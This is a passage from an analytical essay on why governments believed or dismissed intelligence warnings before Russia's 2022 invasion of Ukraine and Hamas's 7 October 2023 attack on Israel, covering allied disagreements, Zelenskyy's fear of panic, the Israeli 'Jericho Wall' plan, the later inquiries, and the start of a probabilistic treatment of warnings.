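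In mid-November Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, told NATO's intelligence chiefs in Brussels that there was a real chance of a massive invasion, and the head of MI6 agreed. Some of those present dismissed the idea, while others feared that a strong NATO response would provoke an attack. LRT's *‘Only Brits and Balts were onboard’* (2022), summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that only Britain and the Baltic states heeded the warnings. That month the British defence secretary, Ben Wallace, told Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, that Russia would invade and only the timing was in question.

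Biden ordered his staff to share as much intelligence as possible with allies and to make some of it public. In early December officials gave the Washington Post satellite photographs of the Russian build-up and predicted that Russia could have 175,000 troops in place early in the new year. This was the first of the authorised leaks that *Operation Overshare* (Harper's, 2022) describes.

In the first half of January the Americans also learned that Russian troops would invade from several directions, including Belarus, that airborne forces would land at Hostomel airport outside Kyiv, and that assassins would try to kill Zelenskyy. They learned too that Russian officials were listing Ukrainians to intern or execute. Burns flew to Kyiv to tell Zelenskyy in person. About a week later, on 19 January, Zelenskyy said in a video that the risks had existed for years and had not grown. "What has increased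 is the hype around them," he said, as translated in Ukrinform's *Zelensky addresses nation on Russia's aggression, urges citizens not to panic*. He told people to calm down and not to rush out for buckwheat and matches.

In February the American and British embassies left Kyiv. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, spent six hours with Putin and announced that he had "secured an assurance" that Russia would not escalate. Biden spoke to Putin on 12 February and concluded that war was inevitable. By then people were naming 16 February as the day of the attack. In a speech published by the President of Ukraine (2022), Zelenskyy said this was not the first such date and declared the 16th a Day of Unity. The day passed without an invasion. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* notes that critics were already citing the boy who cried wolf to mock the American statements.

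Ukraine's security council met on 22 February. General Valerii Zaluzhnyi, the commander-in-chief, asked for martial law, which would have allowed him to move his troops, and the defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, supported him. Zelenskyy was still worried about panic, and the council voted for a state of emergency instead. A few hours later an aide handed Zelenskyy a report that assassins were on their way.

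Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, landed in Kyiv late the next evening. American, British and Polish intelligence already knew that Russia had given the order to attack. Berlin told its remaining diplomats to leave at once by road, but Kahl declined a place in their midnight convoy because he had important meetings in the morning. Russian missiles began hitting targets around Kyiv shortly before dawn on 24 February, and Polish intelligence officers had to help him leave along roads full of refugees. Kahl later said he had been aware of the dangers, but his decision to stay suggests he did not expect an invasion that night.

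### An invasion that looked irrational

Anyone could see many of the Russian troops on commercial satellite images, so nobody disputed that they were there, but governments disagreed about what they were for. Étienne de Poncins, the French ambassador in Kyiv, said his government had the same information about the troops but differed over "what was in Putin's head". According to a British defence intelligence official, the French and Germans began by asking why Putin would invade, and the British by asking why he wouldn't.

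The sceptics had a serious argument. If one in ten of Ukraine's about 40 million people resisted, Russia would face four million opponents, more than 20 for every soldier in the force the Americans were predicting. Many European analysts thought Putin was too rational to invade and was massing troops to extract concessions. General Thierry Burkhard, the chief of the French defence staff, said after the invasion that his services had expected the conquest of Ukraine to have a "monstrous cost" and thought Russia had other options.

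Poland, which saw Russia as a threat, was also unconvinced. It had good information about the Russian units in Belarus that would have to march on Kyiv. Piotr Krawczyk, then head of Polish foreign intelligence, recalled that they were mostly new recruits, short of ammunition, fuel and training. They looked like a distraction from a smaller attack in the Donbas, the eastern region where Ukraine had been fighting Russian proxies since 2014.

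Ukrainian intelligence reached the same conclusion. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022) explains why. The force north of Kyiv seemed too small to surround and take the city, and the ground there was bad for a major attack. Ukraine had also intercepted communications showing that the soldiers did not think they were going to war. This evidence contradicted what Western governments were saying about Kyiv, and Ukrainian analysts took the contradiction as a sign that someone was trying to influence them. They thought Russia wanted to draw the Ukrainian army away from the Donbas, so Ukraine left about half of its manoeuvre brigades there.

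The intercepts were evidence against an invasion, and stronger than a theory about Putin's character. But Putin had told so few people about the plan that his own soldiers could not reveal it. Most units received their orders a day or less before they crossed the border. Most of the Egyptian army had been equally unaware of the planned attack in 1973.

### Right about the plan, wrong about Putin

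Much of what the sceptics believed about the plan was correct. Russia failed to take Kyiv, and after four years of war it had gained an extra 13 per cent of Ukraine's territory and lost an estimated 400,000 soldiers, all killed. A European intelligence official told the Guardian that the idea of walking into Kyiv and installing a puppet government had indeed turned out to be "completely insane".

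To forecast that Putin would not invade, the sceptics also had to assume that he could see the plan was bad. Krawczyk said the Poles had assumed that Russia's intelligence services would tell Putin that Ukrainians would not welcome his troops. But Putin's decision depended on his own expectations, which were very different from theirs. A Western service had obtained Russian estimates that only a tenth of Ukrainians would fight. Anyone who saw this figure before the war should have thought an invasion more likely, because it meant that Moscow expected nine Ukrainians in ten to support the Russians or put up with them.

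Zabrodskyi and colleagues describe how Moscow became so confident. The FSB, Russia's domestic security service, had surveys in which Ukrainians appeared apathetic and distrustful of their leaders. Russia's top general, Valery Gerasimov, vouched for the army. A very small group drew up the plan, and there is no sign that anyone asked what would happen if one of its main assumptions was false. The secrecy that made the plan hard to detect also kept it from the Russian experts who might have criticised it. One adviser, Dmitry Kozak, told Putin that an invasion would be a disaster, but Kozak realised only on 21 February that one was coming. According to Fortune (2022), American officials later found that Putin's senior advisers were afraid to tell him the truth. That finding concerns the weeks after the invasion, so it is only indirect evidence of what he heard beforehand.

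The plan was also less hopeless than the sceptics thought. Zabrodskyi and colleagues believe it could have succeeded if Russia had carried it out competently, and that it came closer than most people realise. The Russians outnumbered the defenders twelve to one north of Kyiv. Two of the four authors took part in Ukraine's wartime decisions, and much of their data is secret, so they describe their work as testimony rather than scholarship. Still, Ukrainian officers had little reason to exaggerate how weak their position had been.

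The Americans and British correctly predicted the invasion but made the opposite mistake of expecting it to succeed. Haines thought Russia would take Kyiv in a couple of weeks, and British officials planned for a Ukrainian government in exile. An American intelligence official said this was partly because they relied too heavily on Russia's own estimates of its strength, which came from a system that rewards people for making things sound better than they are.

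This mistake probably made the invasion easier to predict. Officials who thought Kyiv would fall quickly did not have to explain why Putin would begin something so foolish. Their prediction also rested on detailed evidence of Russian planning, including for a new political order in Ukraine after the conquest. But expecting Kyiv to fall quickly left them badly placed to answer the Europeans' main objection. They did not believe the best reply, which was that Putin was about to make an enormous mistake.

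It also made them less helpful to Ukraine. When Reznikov visited the Pentagon in November 2021, he asked whether the Americans would send more and better weapons, since they were so sure of an attack. They refused. He compared Ukraine to a neighbour with three days to live, whom people pity but don't give expensive medicine. In an August 2022 Washington Post interview (Khurshudyan, *An interview with Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky*), Zelenskyy similarly complained that he had asked for weapons to stop the attack and had received warnings.

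### Iraq and the hidden sources

The United States had justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq with claims about weapons that turned out not to exist. One European foreign minister reminded Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, of this during a heated conversation, saying that he had been "one of those who believed you" then. John Foreman, the British defence attaché in Moscow, met his NATO colleagues every two weeks and tried, mostly without success, to persuade the Europeans among them. He was sure their reluctance was a legacy of Iraq. Some officials also remembered that Washington had in 2021 vastly overestimated how long the Afghan government would last, according to the Washington Post investigation quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Road to War* (2022).

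Distrust of this kind is a reason to give American claims less weight, but by itself it would have left the Europeans unsure what Putin intended. Many of them were confident that he was bluffing, and that confidence came from their view of Putin. The Polish case also suggests that people could doubt the warnings without distrust over Iraq, because Poland had joined the 2003 invasion and based its doubts in 2022 on the state of the troops in Belarus.

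The Americans could not restore trust by showing where their information came from. They and the British shared more than usual, but often disguised the origin of the most sensitive material because exposing a source could have cost lives. "They warned us, they really did," the same foreign minister said, but the Americans also told them, "You have to take our word for it." Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, instead remembers thinking that the evidence was overwhelming and that the Americans had withheld nothing that would have changed the Europeans' minds.

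Both could be right. The Europeans accepted the number of troops, which they could check themselves, but doubted what the Americans said about the troops' purpose. Much of the evidence for that purpose came from sources the Americans were hiding. A report that Russia was planning a new government for Kyiv is strong evidence if it comes from inside the Russian general staff, but weak evidence if it comes from an exile repeating gossip. A reader who cannot tell which has to rely on the sender's reputation, and for some Europeans the Americans' reputation was still damaged.

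Even with full access to the American intelligence, allies might have reached a different conclusion. The Guardian's sources pointed to satellite images and intercepts, possibly including some from the general staff's planning department. The newspaper found no sign of a spy close to Putin with a copy of the war plan. Nobody mentioned an invasion in the intercepted military communications, though some of the messages described actions that made little sense without one. As late as December the Americans had no solid evidence that Putin had made up his mind, and they had inferred much of what they were telling their allies.

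### Conflicting advice in Kyiv

The United States and Britain were warning Zelenskyy of an invasion while, according to a senior Ukrainian official, the French and Germans were telling him, "Don't listen to this, it's all nonsense." Zelenskyy had limited intelligence services of his own, so he could reasonably see disagreement among his allies as a sign that the evidence was weak. But the French and Germans do not seem to have had secret information suggesting that Russia would not invade. They had looked at the same troops and reasoned about Putin's interests, as Zelenskyy had, so their agreement with him was little additional evidence that he was right.

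Reassurance also came from Moscow. Several Ukrainian sources said that Zelenskyy's chief of staff, Andriy Yermak, had persuaded him that a large invasion was unthinkable, because Russia preferred covert methods that it could deny. Yermak regularly spoke to Kozak, then Putin's negotiator on the Donbas. If Kozak told him that the American warnings were absurd, he probably believed it, because Putin had hidden the invasion plan from him too, and even hours of questioning would not have revealed a lie.

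### The fear of panic

Zelenskyy's own explanation is that a public alarm would have helped Russia. People would have fled with their money, and the government might have collapsed before any Russian soldier crossed the border. He told Khurshudyan that an open warning would have cost Ukraine $7 billion a month from October, and that Russia would then have taken the country in three days. In his speech of 14 February, he said that spreading panic among citizens and investors was part of the war against Ukraine.

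Strictly, this is a reason to keep quiet about a warning, not to disbelieve it. But Zelenskyy suspected that Russia's whole plan was to cause panic. If so, the troops were there to frighten Ukrainians, and each American warning about them helped Moscow. As with Stalin's belief in a coming ultimatum, more troops and louder warnings both seemed to confirm the theory.

In the interview, Zelenskyy claimed both that he had disbelieved the warnings and that he had believed them but hidden it. He said he had asked for weapons "because we believed there will be an invasion", but when Khurshudyan asked directly whether he had expected a full-scale war, he replied, "How can you believe this?" He also complained that the warnings had come in "general phrases". This is hard to reconcile with the American account of Burns's visit, which included the landing at Hostomel. When Khurshudyan raised that account,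 Zelenskyy did not deny it, but said Ukraine itself had told its partners about Russian training to seize airports.

Zelensky's behaviour suggests that he mostly did not believe the warnings. In November 2021 he sent a senior security official on a secret mission to a European capital to say that the war scare was fake and that the Americans were using it to put pressure on Russia. He would hardly have said this in private to people who might help him if he had expected an invasion. In the second week of February he heard an intercepted message in which the commander of a Chechen unit in Belarus reported that his men would soon be in Kyiv, but he remained unconvinced. On 23 February he told the visiting presidents of Poland and Lithuania that they might not see him alive again, but his wife had not packed an emergency suitcase when they went to bed that night.

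His subordinates did not press him very hard. One senior official said that many people were uneasy, but that everyone seemed to have decided "the safest thing was to agree with the president".

### Who changed their minds

The Poles came to believe the warnings in the last two weeks, partly because of new intelligence about the Russian troops in Belarus. They had been doubtful because they thought those troops were unfit to march on Kyiv, so this evidence was the most likely to change their minds, and they had good information of their own about Belarus. French and German intelligence accepted near the end that Russia might take some kind of military action, but still ruled out a full-scale attack on Kyiv.

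In Ukraine, the people who saw secret Russian activity firsthand tended to worry earlier than the politicians. Ivan Bakanov, who ran the security service, the SBU, had once thought a deal with Russia was possible. He then watched Russian agents try to recruit junior staff and drivers as well as senior officials. This suggested that Russia was not bluffing, because a bluffing government wants people to see its tanks and gains nothing from recruiting drivers in secret.

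Once Sullivan realised he could not persuade Zelenskyy, he concentrated on Ukraine's officers, hoping they would raise the alarm from below. In January, American warnings and its own information prompted a small group in the military intelligence agency, HUR, to begin preparing. Its members rented safe houses around Kyiv and withdrew large amounts of cash, calling this a month-long training exercise. When no war had come by mid-February, they extended the exercise by another month. On 18 February, a Western official spent three hours taking HUR's chief, Kyrylo Budanov, through the Russian plan to seize Hostomel. The briefing helped with some late defensive planning.

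Zaluzhnyi moved into his headquarters in January, and in February his senior commanders rehearsed their response to several kinds of invasion, including an attack on Kyiv. Large troop movements without the president's approval would have been illegal and hard to hide, so these plans stayed on paper. On the evening before the invasion, the generals laid mines in the Black Sea off Odesa and ordered some units to better positions. One of them said all of this was "totally forbidden", and that they could have ended up in court if Russia had not invaded.

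Some people seem to have only half believed the warnings. On 22 February Reznikov argued for martial law, but on the night of the 23rd he set his alarm for six to catch a flight to the Donbas, and Zaluzhnyi woke him at four.

### Would an open alarm have helped?

Zaluzhnyi thinks that Ukraine should have declared martial law in January, or in February at the latest, and that its failure to prepare did it great harm in the first days. Zelenskyy's explanation to the Washington Post angered many civilians, according to the newspaper's follow-up report, which appeared in Stars and Stripes (2022). Sevgil Musaieva, the editor of the news site Ukrainska Pravda, said that the $7 billion a month had to be weighed against the lives lost and the people trapped under occupation. The writer Kateryna Babkina said it was a crime not to warn families with children, the elderly and the disabled.

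Zelenskyy's defenders answer that raising the alarm would have made things worse or made no difference. One HUR general told the Guardian that millions would have fled and the country would most likely have fallen. Valerii Pekar, who teaches at a Kyiv business school, pointed out that the American warnings had been in the news for months, so anyone who wanted to pack a bag could have done so.

Nobody can test the claim about panic. Ukrainians had been moving money abroad since December despite Zelenskyy's reassurances, which suggests that the fear of panic was realistic but also that his public calm did not prevent the damage. His estimate that Russia would have won in three days is a guess, and he has an obvious interest in it.

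Military preparation did not always require a public warning. Ukraine could have stocked blood banks or planned evacuations with little publicity. Dispersing air defences before the attack also made a great difference. Zabrodskyi and colleagues report that in the first 48 hours Russia struck about 75 per cent of Ukraine's fixed air-defence sites but only about 10 per cent of the mobile ones. Ukraine had begun to disperse its ammunition a week before the invasion, and its aircraft and air defences only hours before, without raising a public alarm.

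Ukraine's placement of its troops is harder to justify. It ordered troops towards Kyiv only about seven hours before the invasion, and many were still on the road when it began. No major units guarded the approach from Crimea, although the national defence plan called for them, and the southern cities of Melitopol and Kherson fell with minimal fighting. Zelenskyy's statement that Ukraine was "as strong as we could be" is therefore hard to accept. Full mobilisation would have been very expensive, especially if Russia had kept its troops at the border for months. Moving existing brigades a week or two earlier would have cost much less and would probably have caused less panic than a speech telling people to prepare for war, though Russia might have noticed and changed its plan.

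## Israel and the Hamas attack, 2023

American officials took their warnings about Ukraine directly to Zelenskyy, but most of the evidence before the Hamas attack on Israel reached only officers well below the prime minister, who did not think it meant war. At 6:29 a.m. on 7 October 2023, a Saturday and a Jewish holiday, rockets began flying from the Gaza Strip, and about 5,000 gunmen crossed the border. They killed around 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Only some 400 combat soldiers and a dozen tanks were guarding the border. The attack came fifty years and a day after the start of the 1973 war, which Israeli intelligence had been teaching its analysts about ever since.

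### What Israel believed about Hamas

The prevailing Israeli assumption was that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, was deterred and wanted calm. Israeli officers also believed that it could not carry out a large attack. In *Bringing Politics Back In*, the political scientist Janice Gross Stein describes what supported these beliefs.

Hamas fought Israel in May 2021 and, in the Israeli view, lost heavily. It then stayed out when Israel fought a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, in 2022 and again in May 2023. Qatar was sending money to Gaza with Israel's consent, and thousands of Gazans had permits to work in Israel, so Hamas seemed to have something to lose. Its leader in Gaza, Yahya Sinwar, had asked an interviewer in 2018 who would want to "face a nuclear power with slingshots". Israel also intercepted reassuring conversations between senior Hamas figures, who apparently staged some of them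 for Israeli listeners.

Sinwar may have meant what he said in 2018. Stein thinks he changed his mind around 2021, and the Israeli press reported that year that an intelligence profile now described him as unpredictable. So this assumption went out of date, as the Concept had, and it also rested on weaker evidence. In 1973 Israel had reports of what Egypt's leaders said they needed before they would fight, whereas in 2023 it relied mainly on what Hamas had not done. Both a deterred organisation and one saving its forces for a surprise attack would have stayed out of those two rounds of fighting.

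Israel's confidence that Hamas could not mount a large attack came largely from a new border barrier, which cost over a billion dollars and combined an underground wall with sensors, cameras and remotely operated guns. Southern Command's worst case was an incursion by about 70 men at two places, according to Zitun in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*. When someone asked its commander, Eliezer Toledano, about a mass attack, he replied that there was "no such scenario". The army apparently never tested the barrier. On 7 October Hamas used cheap drones to disable the towers that carried the cameras' signals, so soldiers in the control rooms could not see the breaches.

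These beliefs also affected what Israel tried to find out. In the months before the attack, military intelligence collected less information about the intentions of Hamas's battalion and brigade commanders and concentrated on rockets. Only three junior people remained in the department responsible for warning of an invasion. Army investigators later complained that analysts had thought too much about Hamas's intentions and too little about its capabilities. That complaint is consistent with the cut in collection, because the analysts were relying on a belief about intentions that they had largely stopped checking.

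### The plan called "Jericho Wall"

In April 2022 Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, obtained a Hamas attack plan that the Israelis code-named "Jericho Wall". It called for a rocket barrage, drone attacks on the cameras and automatic guns, and gunmen on paragliders and motorcycles who would seize outposts and villages and take hostages. Intelligence officers judged the plan unrealistic. It had no date, but they understood that Hamas would choose a Saturday or a holiday, when fewer soldiers were on duty.

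Israel had been receiving information since 2016 or 2017 about a Hamas plan to break through the defences of the Gaza Division, the force guarding the border, according to the Israeli broadcaster Kan. The army issued instructions in 2018 to study the threat, and an updated plan followed in 2019. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, also learned of the plan as early as 2018 but did not consider it realistic, according to the service's own inquiry, reported by Michigan Public (2025). The senior officers who discussed the 2022 version did not know about the earlier ones and treated it as new. A single ambitious plan might be wishful thinking by an enemy's staff, but the officers would have had much more reason to take this one seriously if they had known that Hamas had been developing it for about six years.

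Some people in the army tried to act on Hamas's attack plan. In May 2022 the Gaza Division's intelligence staff circulated a detailed analysis with maps. In July Yaron Finkelman, then head of the army's Operations Division, ordered preparations for war based on the plan, but nothing came of the order. Shlomi Binder, who ran the same division by the time of the attack, was never briefed on the plan, according to Ynetnews' *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan*. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, first heard of it two weeks into the war, although he had led military intelligence and Southern Command.

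Commanders say they sent a report to the offices of the chief of staff, the defence minister and the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Stein writes that it never reached them. *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October* (Jones and Pinfold, 2025) also finds no evidence that political leaders knew of the plan. On this evidence, officers dismissed "Jericho Wall" and did not get it to Netanyahu, so he had no chance to dismiss it himself.

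### The observers and the exercise

Young women conscripts along the Gaza border watched the camera footage for anything unusual. In the summer of 2023 they reported Hamas fighters training to destroy border posts and attacking mock-ups of Israeli tanks. They also saw a replica of an observation post, and drones flying close to the fence almost every day. One of them, Noa Melman, wrote three reports. More senior officers replied that Hamas was keeping up its fighters' skills and morale. One observer recalled being told that the women were "our eyes, not the head". Southern Command's senior intelligence officer dismissed the reports as alarmist.

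Some of the women blamed male chauvinism. Jones and Pinfold think it may have contributed but caution against giving it too much weight, since officers also dismissed the captured plan.

In the clearest warning, the writer said that Hamas had rehearsed the captured plan, "Jericho Wall", which was "no longer just on paper". She thought Israel would probably not get enough notice to prevent an attack, so she proposed working out in advance how to limit the damage. Stein attributes the message to a border observer, but other accounts attribute it to an analyst in Unit 8200. An analyst seems more likely, because the writer knew the plan well. The warning was unusually good because she gave her grounds and her proposal did not depend on knowing the date.

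On 19 September the Gaza Division distributed its own report on Hamas units practising raids and hostage-taking, but its intelligence officials remained convinced that there was "no chance" of a significant ground attack. They therefore saw no reason to take even the precautions that people might take against an unlikely attack.

Some officers in Southern Command did expect a small raid around Yom Kippur, on 24 and 25 September. According to Haaretz reporting that Stein cites, they recommended a pre-emptive strike. The army's leaders refused but sent extra infantry battalions to the border and put the air force on alert. When no attack came, officers concluded that Sinwar had seen the preparations and backed down. The army denies that it received any warning or considered a strike.

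If the reporting is accurate, the episode had much the same effect as the false alarm of spring 1973. The officers concluded that the battalions had stopped Sinwar. That was a reason to leave them in place, but the army moved forces away from the border to show him that Israel wanted quiet. Hamas had already postponed attacks planned for the autumn of 2022 and Passover 2023, so an uneventful holiday was weak evidence that it had given up the idea.

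### The night of 6–7 October

Military intelligence and Southern Command received at least five warning signs the night before the attack, according to findings that Ynetnews described three years later. Hamas had activated Israeli SIM cards in Gaza, dozens in Ynetnews's account and hundreds in Stein's. Its rocket units were making unusual movements, its anti-tank forces had changed their deployment, and senior Hamas officials were behaving suspiciously. There was movement near a bunker belonging to the group's military commander, Mohammed Deif, and Israeli intelligence detected Deif entering an underground shelter.

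Officers found a harmless explanation for each sign. At about 11 p.m., a young intelligence officer received indications that a well-known Hamas commander was preparing a raid. The Gaza Division's officers called this routine training, and senior officers who discussed it by telephone at midnight agreed. They considered the SIM cards "a weak signal", because Hamas had activated such cards before without attacking. At about 3 a.m., Ronen Bar, the director of the Shin Bet, and an official from the prime minister's office joined another call. The participants again concluded that Hamas was holding an exercise or, at worst, preparing a small kidnapping. They sent a special team south and alerted two other units, but did not order large reinforcements, and nobody informed Netanyahu.

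Each explanation plausibly dismissed one sign, but nobody seems to have asked how often all five would appear on the same night. Suppose each sign was only twice as likely before an attack as on a quiet night. If the signs were independent, together they would raise a one-in-a-thousand chance of attack to about 3 per cent. They were not independent, since a big exercise could produce several at once, so the increase should be smaller. But even a 1 per cent chance of an invasion would have justified waking the soldiers on the border.

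Finkelman concluded in 2022 that Hamas might achieve surprise by disguising its preparations as a drill. By October 2023 he was head of Southern Command. In the three o'clock call he made the mistake he had warned about, according to an earlier investigation that Zitun cites.

One of Unit 8200's collection systems also failed at about eleven and came back only at five. The unit's commander says he reported the failure to Halevi, Ronen Bar and the head of military intelligence, but for unknown reasons they did not receive the report. They may therefore have been reassured when the system did not confirm signs of an attack, without knowing that it was down. Elazar and Dayan had been in much the same position in 1973 over Zeira's listening devices.

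### What the army investigated

The army released its first investigations in February 2025. Shoval (2025), in *The verdict is clear*, counts 77 reports by 238 investigators and notes the criticism that the chief of staff was essentially investigating himself. A senior officer told reporters that 7 October was a "complete failure" (Eglash, 2025). The investigators found that the army had misjudged Hamas for years and made no systematic effort to challenge its own view, but they did not hold any individual responsible. One of the central investigations also concluded that nobody had detected any sign of the attack in advance, "not even at the lowest intelligence level", which is very hard to reconcile with the observers' reports.

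Halevi's successor, Eyal Zamir, appointed a committee of experts under a retired general, Sami Turgeman, to check this work. The committee reported in November 2025. It rated ten of 25 investigations as professional and comprehensive, according to The JC, and Bob writes in *New IDF probe reveals failures in five Oct. 7 investigations* that five would have to be redone. The committee credited the observers with noticing Hamas's activity well before the war. It concluded that army units had held "high-quality and exceptional intelligence" (quoted in TRT World) and that proper analysis could have led to an alert.

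The committee's statement, published by Israel National News, lists six causes:

- a mistaken view of the threat from Hamas;
- the intelligence failure;
- neglect of the "Jericho Wall" plan;
- a poor organisational and operational culture;
- a lasting gap between the threats the army defined and its preparations for them;
- bad decisions on the last night.

Israel's mistaken view of Hamas probably explains much of the rest of the failure. An army that thinks an invasion is impossible will disregard a plan for one and mistake the start of the invasion for an exercise.

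The committee examined only the army's internal investigations, not the army's dealings with political leaders or other security agencies. It said that nobody had adequately investigated how the army handled "Jericho Wall" or the intelligence from earlier years. Zamir then asked Roni Numa, another retired general, to investigate the handling of the plan, but his mandate also excludes politicians, according to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*. Numa said in the summer of 2026 that Israel had failed for almost a decade to understand Hamas's plans, although they were in plain view. He was also amazed that serious people had thought speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and the culture.

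In October 2026 Oren Solomon, who had led one of the army's investigation teams, complained on the radio that Numa's panel had published nothing in ten months. According to the Israeli news site Srugim, he suspected a political motive, because some of the findings might embarrass Zamir, a former head of Southern Command, and Gadi Eisenkot, a former chief of staff who was running against Netanyahu. Solomon offered no proof, but an army chief is poorly placed to commission an inquiry into years when he held a relevant command.

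### The devil's advocate office

After 1973 Israel created a special research unit inside military intelligence to act as devil's advocate by arguing against the prevailing estimate. Israel also no longer relied on military intelligence alone. By 2023 the Shin Bet had the main responsibility for collecting information about Hamas in Gaza, so it could have disagreed with military intelligence, but it shared the same belief.

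Stein writes that governments have repeatedly tried devil's advocates, but that hierarchy, routine and the pull of consensus wear them down. Colleagues also learn little from a devil's advocate's disagreement, because an officer who must always argue the opposite will do so with or without good grounds.

Israeli intelligence officers argued more about Hezbollah than about Hamas. In *I was caught by surprise on Oct. 7*, an essay published by JNS, a former lieutenant colonel who ran the analysis of Hezbollah describes a large network of Lebanon specialists who challenged one another's assessments, whereas Gaza had only a small group. Stein similarly reports frequent arguments over Hezbollah's intentions in Northern Command, while in the south "everyone toed the same line". Both fronts came under the same directorate with the same devil's advocate unit, so something else must explain the difference.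 The former officer points to contempt for Hamas, which he had heard colleagues dismiss as "stupid Palestinians" who were distracting Israel from Iran and its allies.

He also thinks that ordinary professional checks had weakened because the service valued speed over thoroughness, and that there was so much information that anyone with a false belief could find reports to confirm it. Bar-Joseph told Ynetnews that the legacy of 1973 had become "largely ceremonial".

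According to Bar-Joseph, many people in military intelligence warned of the danger in 1973 and Zeira ignored them, while in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong along with its head. Some people did dissent in 2023, including the observers and the author of the message about the exercise, but most of them were of low rank. Some higher-ranking officers may also have kept doubts to themselves, since one senior officer said afterwards that officers had been afraid to speak to their superiors. Still, the difference affects how much a leader can learn by questioning more officers. If Meir had questioned more of Zeira's officers, she could have found several who expected war, but Netanyahu could have questioned a dozen senior officers about Gaza and heard the same reassurance from nearly all of them.

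### Stein on political priorities

Stein argues that psychology can explain how people protect a belief from contrary evidence, but not which beliefs they will protect. To explain which ones they protect, she looks at what political leaders wanted. Netanyahu's coalition, formed in December 2022, depended on two far-right parties whose main aim was to expand Israeli settlement in the West Bank. They also wanted to weaken the Supreme Court, which sometimes ruled against the settlers, and the government's plan to do this set off huge protests.

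In March and July 2023 Amit Sa'ar, the head of research in military intelligence, wrote to Netanyahu that the domestic crisis was encouraging Iran, Hezbollah and Hamas to attack. Ronen Bar also warned him in July that war was coming. Taking these warnings seriously would have meant giving up legislation that held the coalition together. Netanyahu called them exaggerated and let it be known that he expected detailed information to support any future warning of war.

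The estimate that Hamas was deterred suited the same government. A quiet Hamas in Gaza weakened the rival Palestinian Authority, which made a Palestinian state less likely. It also freed soldiers for the West Bank, where Stein counts 21 or 22 battalions on the morning of the attack. Jones and Pinfold put the figure at 32, with two around Gaza. Ministers therefore had no reason to ask how the intelligence services knew that Hamas was deterred. On Stein's account, leaders' political priorities determined which estimates they challenged.

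Stein contrasts this with 1973, when Meir and Dayan repeatedly questioned their advisers. Both leaders were still surprised, so it isn't obvious that questions would have helped in 2023. Stein replies that Zeira misled them about the listening devices, and that an honest answer might have changed the outcome. This is a fair reply, but in 2023 the advisers' honest answers would have been wrong. The most useful question would have been what direct evidence the advisers had of Hamas's intentions, because they had very little.

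Stein's account explains the government's lack of curiosity better than it explains the intelligence estimate. Kan reports that the belief in deterrence lasted under three chiefs of staff, so it was older than this coalition. Stein does not claim that the politicians caused that belief. Jones and Pinfold go further and argue that the agencies deferred to assumptions and priorities set by the prime minister's office. Establishing that would require evidence that analysts softened particular estimates to please the office.

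The warnings Netanyahu rejected were also general. His defenders say Ronen Bar never mentioned a specific threat from Gaza, and the former lieutenant colonel confirms that the security services expected trouble from Hezbollah or Iran. A prime minister who believed the warnings completely might well have reinforced the Lebanese border. Turgeman's committee found that senior officers had warned in 2023 that deterrence was weakening, yet the army itself did not change its readiness or deployment.

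### Did foreign leaders warn Netanyahu?

In September 2026 Haaretz published an extract from a book by the journalists Shlomi Eldar and Ruth Yuval. They claim that Mohamed bin Zayed, the president of the United Arab Emirates, called Netanyahu less than two weeks before the attack and warned him that Sinwar was planning a large operation. The Irish Times reports that the Atlantic and the Wall Street Journal then published accounts of a warning from Abbas Kamel, Egypt's intelligence chief at the time. Yoav Gallant, who was defence minister in 2023, says Netanyahu never told him or the chief of staff about either warning.

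Netanyahu denies all of it and accuses the opposition, the media and former intelligence chiefs of inventing stories before the election of 27 October 2026. Egyptian officials made their claim within days of the attack, and his office denied it then. The timing counts against the claim having been invented for the campaign, but Egypt also had an interest in appearing to have known. Gallant's statement is consistent with Netanyahu keeping a warning to himself and with there having been no warning.

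Records of the calls could settle the matter. If the reports are true, a warning about Hamas itself did reach Netanyahu, and he either disbelieved it or failed to pass it on. Even then it may not have specified when or where Hamas would strike, according to CBS News' *What links Israel's Oct. 7 and America's Pearl Harbor and 9/11 disasters?*

### The state inquiry

Israel set up the Agranat Commission within weeks of the 1973 war, but three years after the Hamas attack it still had no equivalent. An unofficial civilian commission led by a retired judge, Varda Alsheikh, blamed Netanyahu and his government as well as the army (Ynetnews, *Civilian inquiry blames Netanyahu, government for October 7 failures*). The president of the Supreme Court would choose the members of a state commission, and Netanyahu opposed setting one up, saying it would be biased against him. In July 2026 his coalition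 passed the first reading of a bill for a six-member committee instead (Ettinger, 2026, *Oct. 7 political inquiry bill passes first reading as opposition boycotts*).

Netanyahu lost his majority in the October election and stayed on as caretaker. On 25 November the new parliament voted 65 to 50, in a preliminary reading, for a five-member state commission with the power to summon witnesses and obtain evidence. It would cover events from the end of the 2014 Gaza war to January 2026 (Benson, 2026, *Knesset takes step toward state inquiry into Oct. 7 attack*). The bill needs three more readings. Karmel writes in *Knesset advances bills to form Oct. 7 state commission of inquiry* that Eisenkot's mandate to form a government expires at the end of December, after which Netanyahu might regain significant influence over legislation.

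Netanyahu has since said that he would accept a state commission, according to The Times of Israel's *In U-turn, Netanyahu says he agrees to Oct. 7 state inquiry*. His offer applies only under a unity government, which would require him and Eisenkot to agree to govern together. Both sides would also have to agree on the judge who leads the commission, which might make any findings against Netanyahu harder for his supporters to dismiss.

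## When disbelief is reasonable

Some of these leaders had fair reasons for doubt. Stalin knew that Britain wanted him in the war, and European analysts in 2022 could show that conquering Ukraine would be ruinous for Russia. To judge whether they reasoned badly, we need to know how much a warning should raise a leader's estimate of the danger, and how high that estimate must be to justify a response.

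Imagine a prime minister whose hostile neighbour has moved troops to the border. Before hearing any warning, she thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of an attack this month, which is her prior probability. Her intelligence service then warns her that an attack is coming. She believes that it warns in 90 per cent of cases where an attack is coming and in 10 per cent of cases where none is. Over 1,000 such months, its record would look like this:

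| | Attack coming | No attack coming |
|---|---|---|
| Service warns | 18 | 98 |
| Service does not warn | 2 | 882 |

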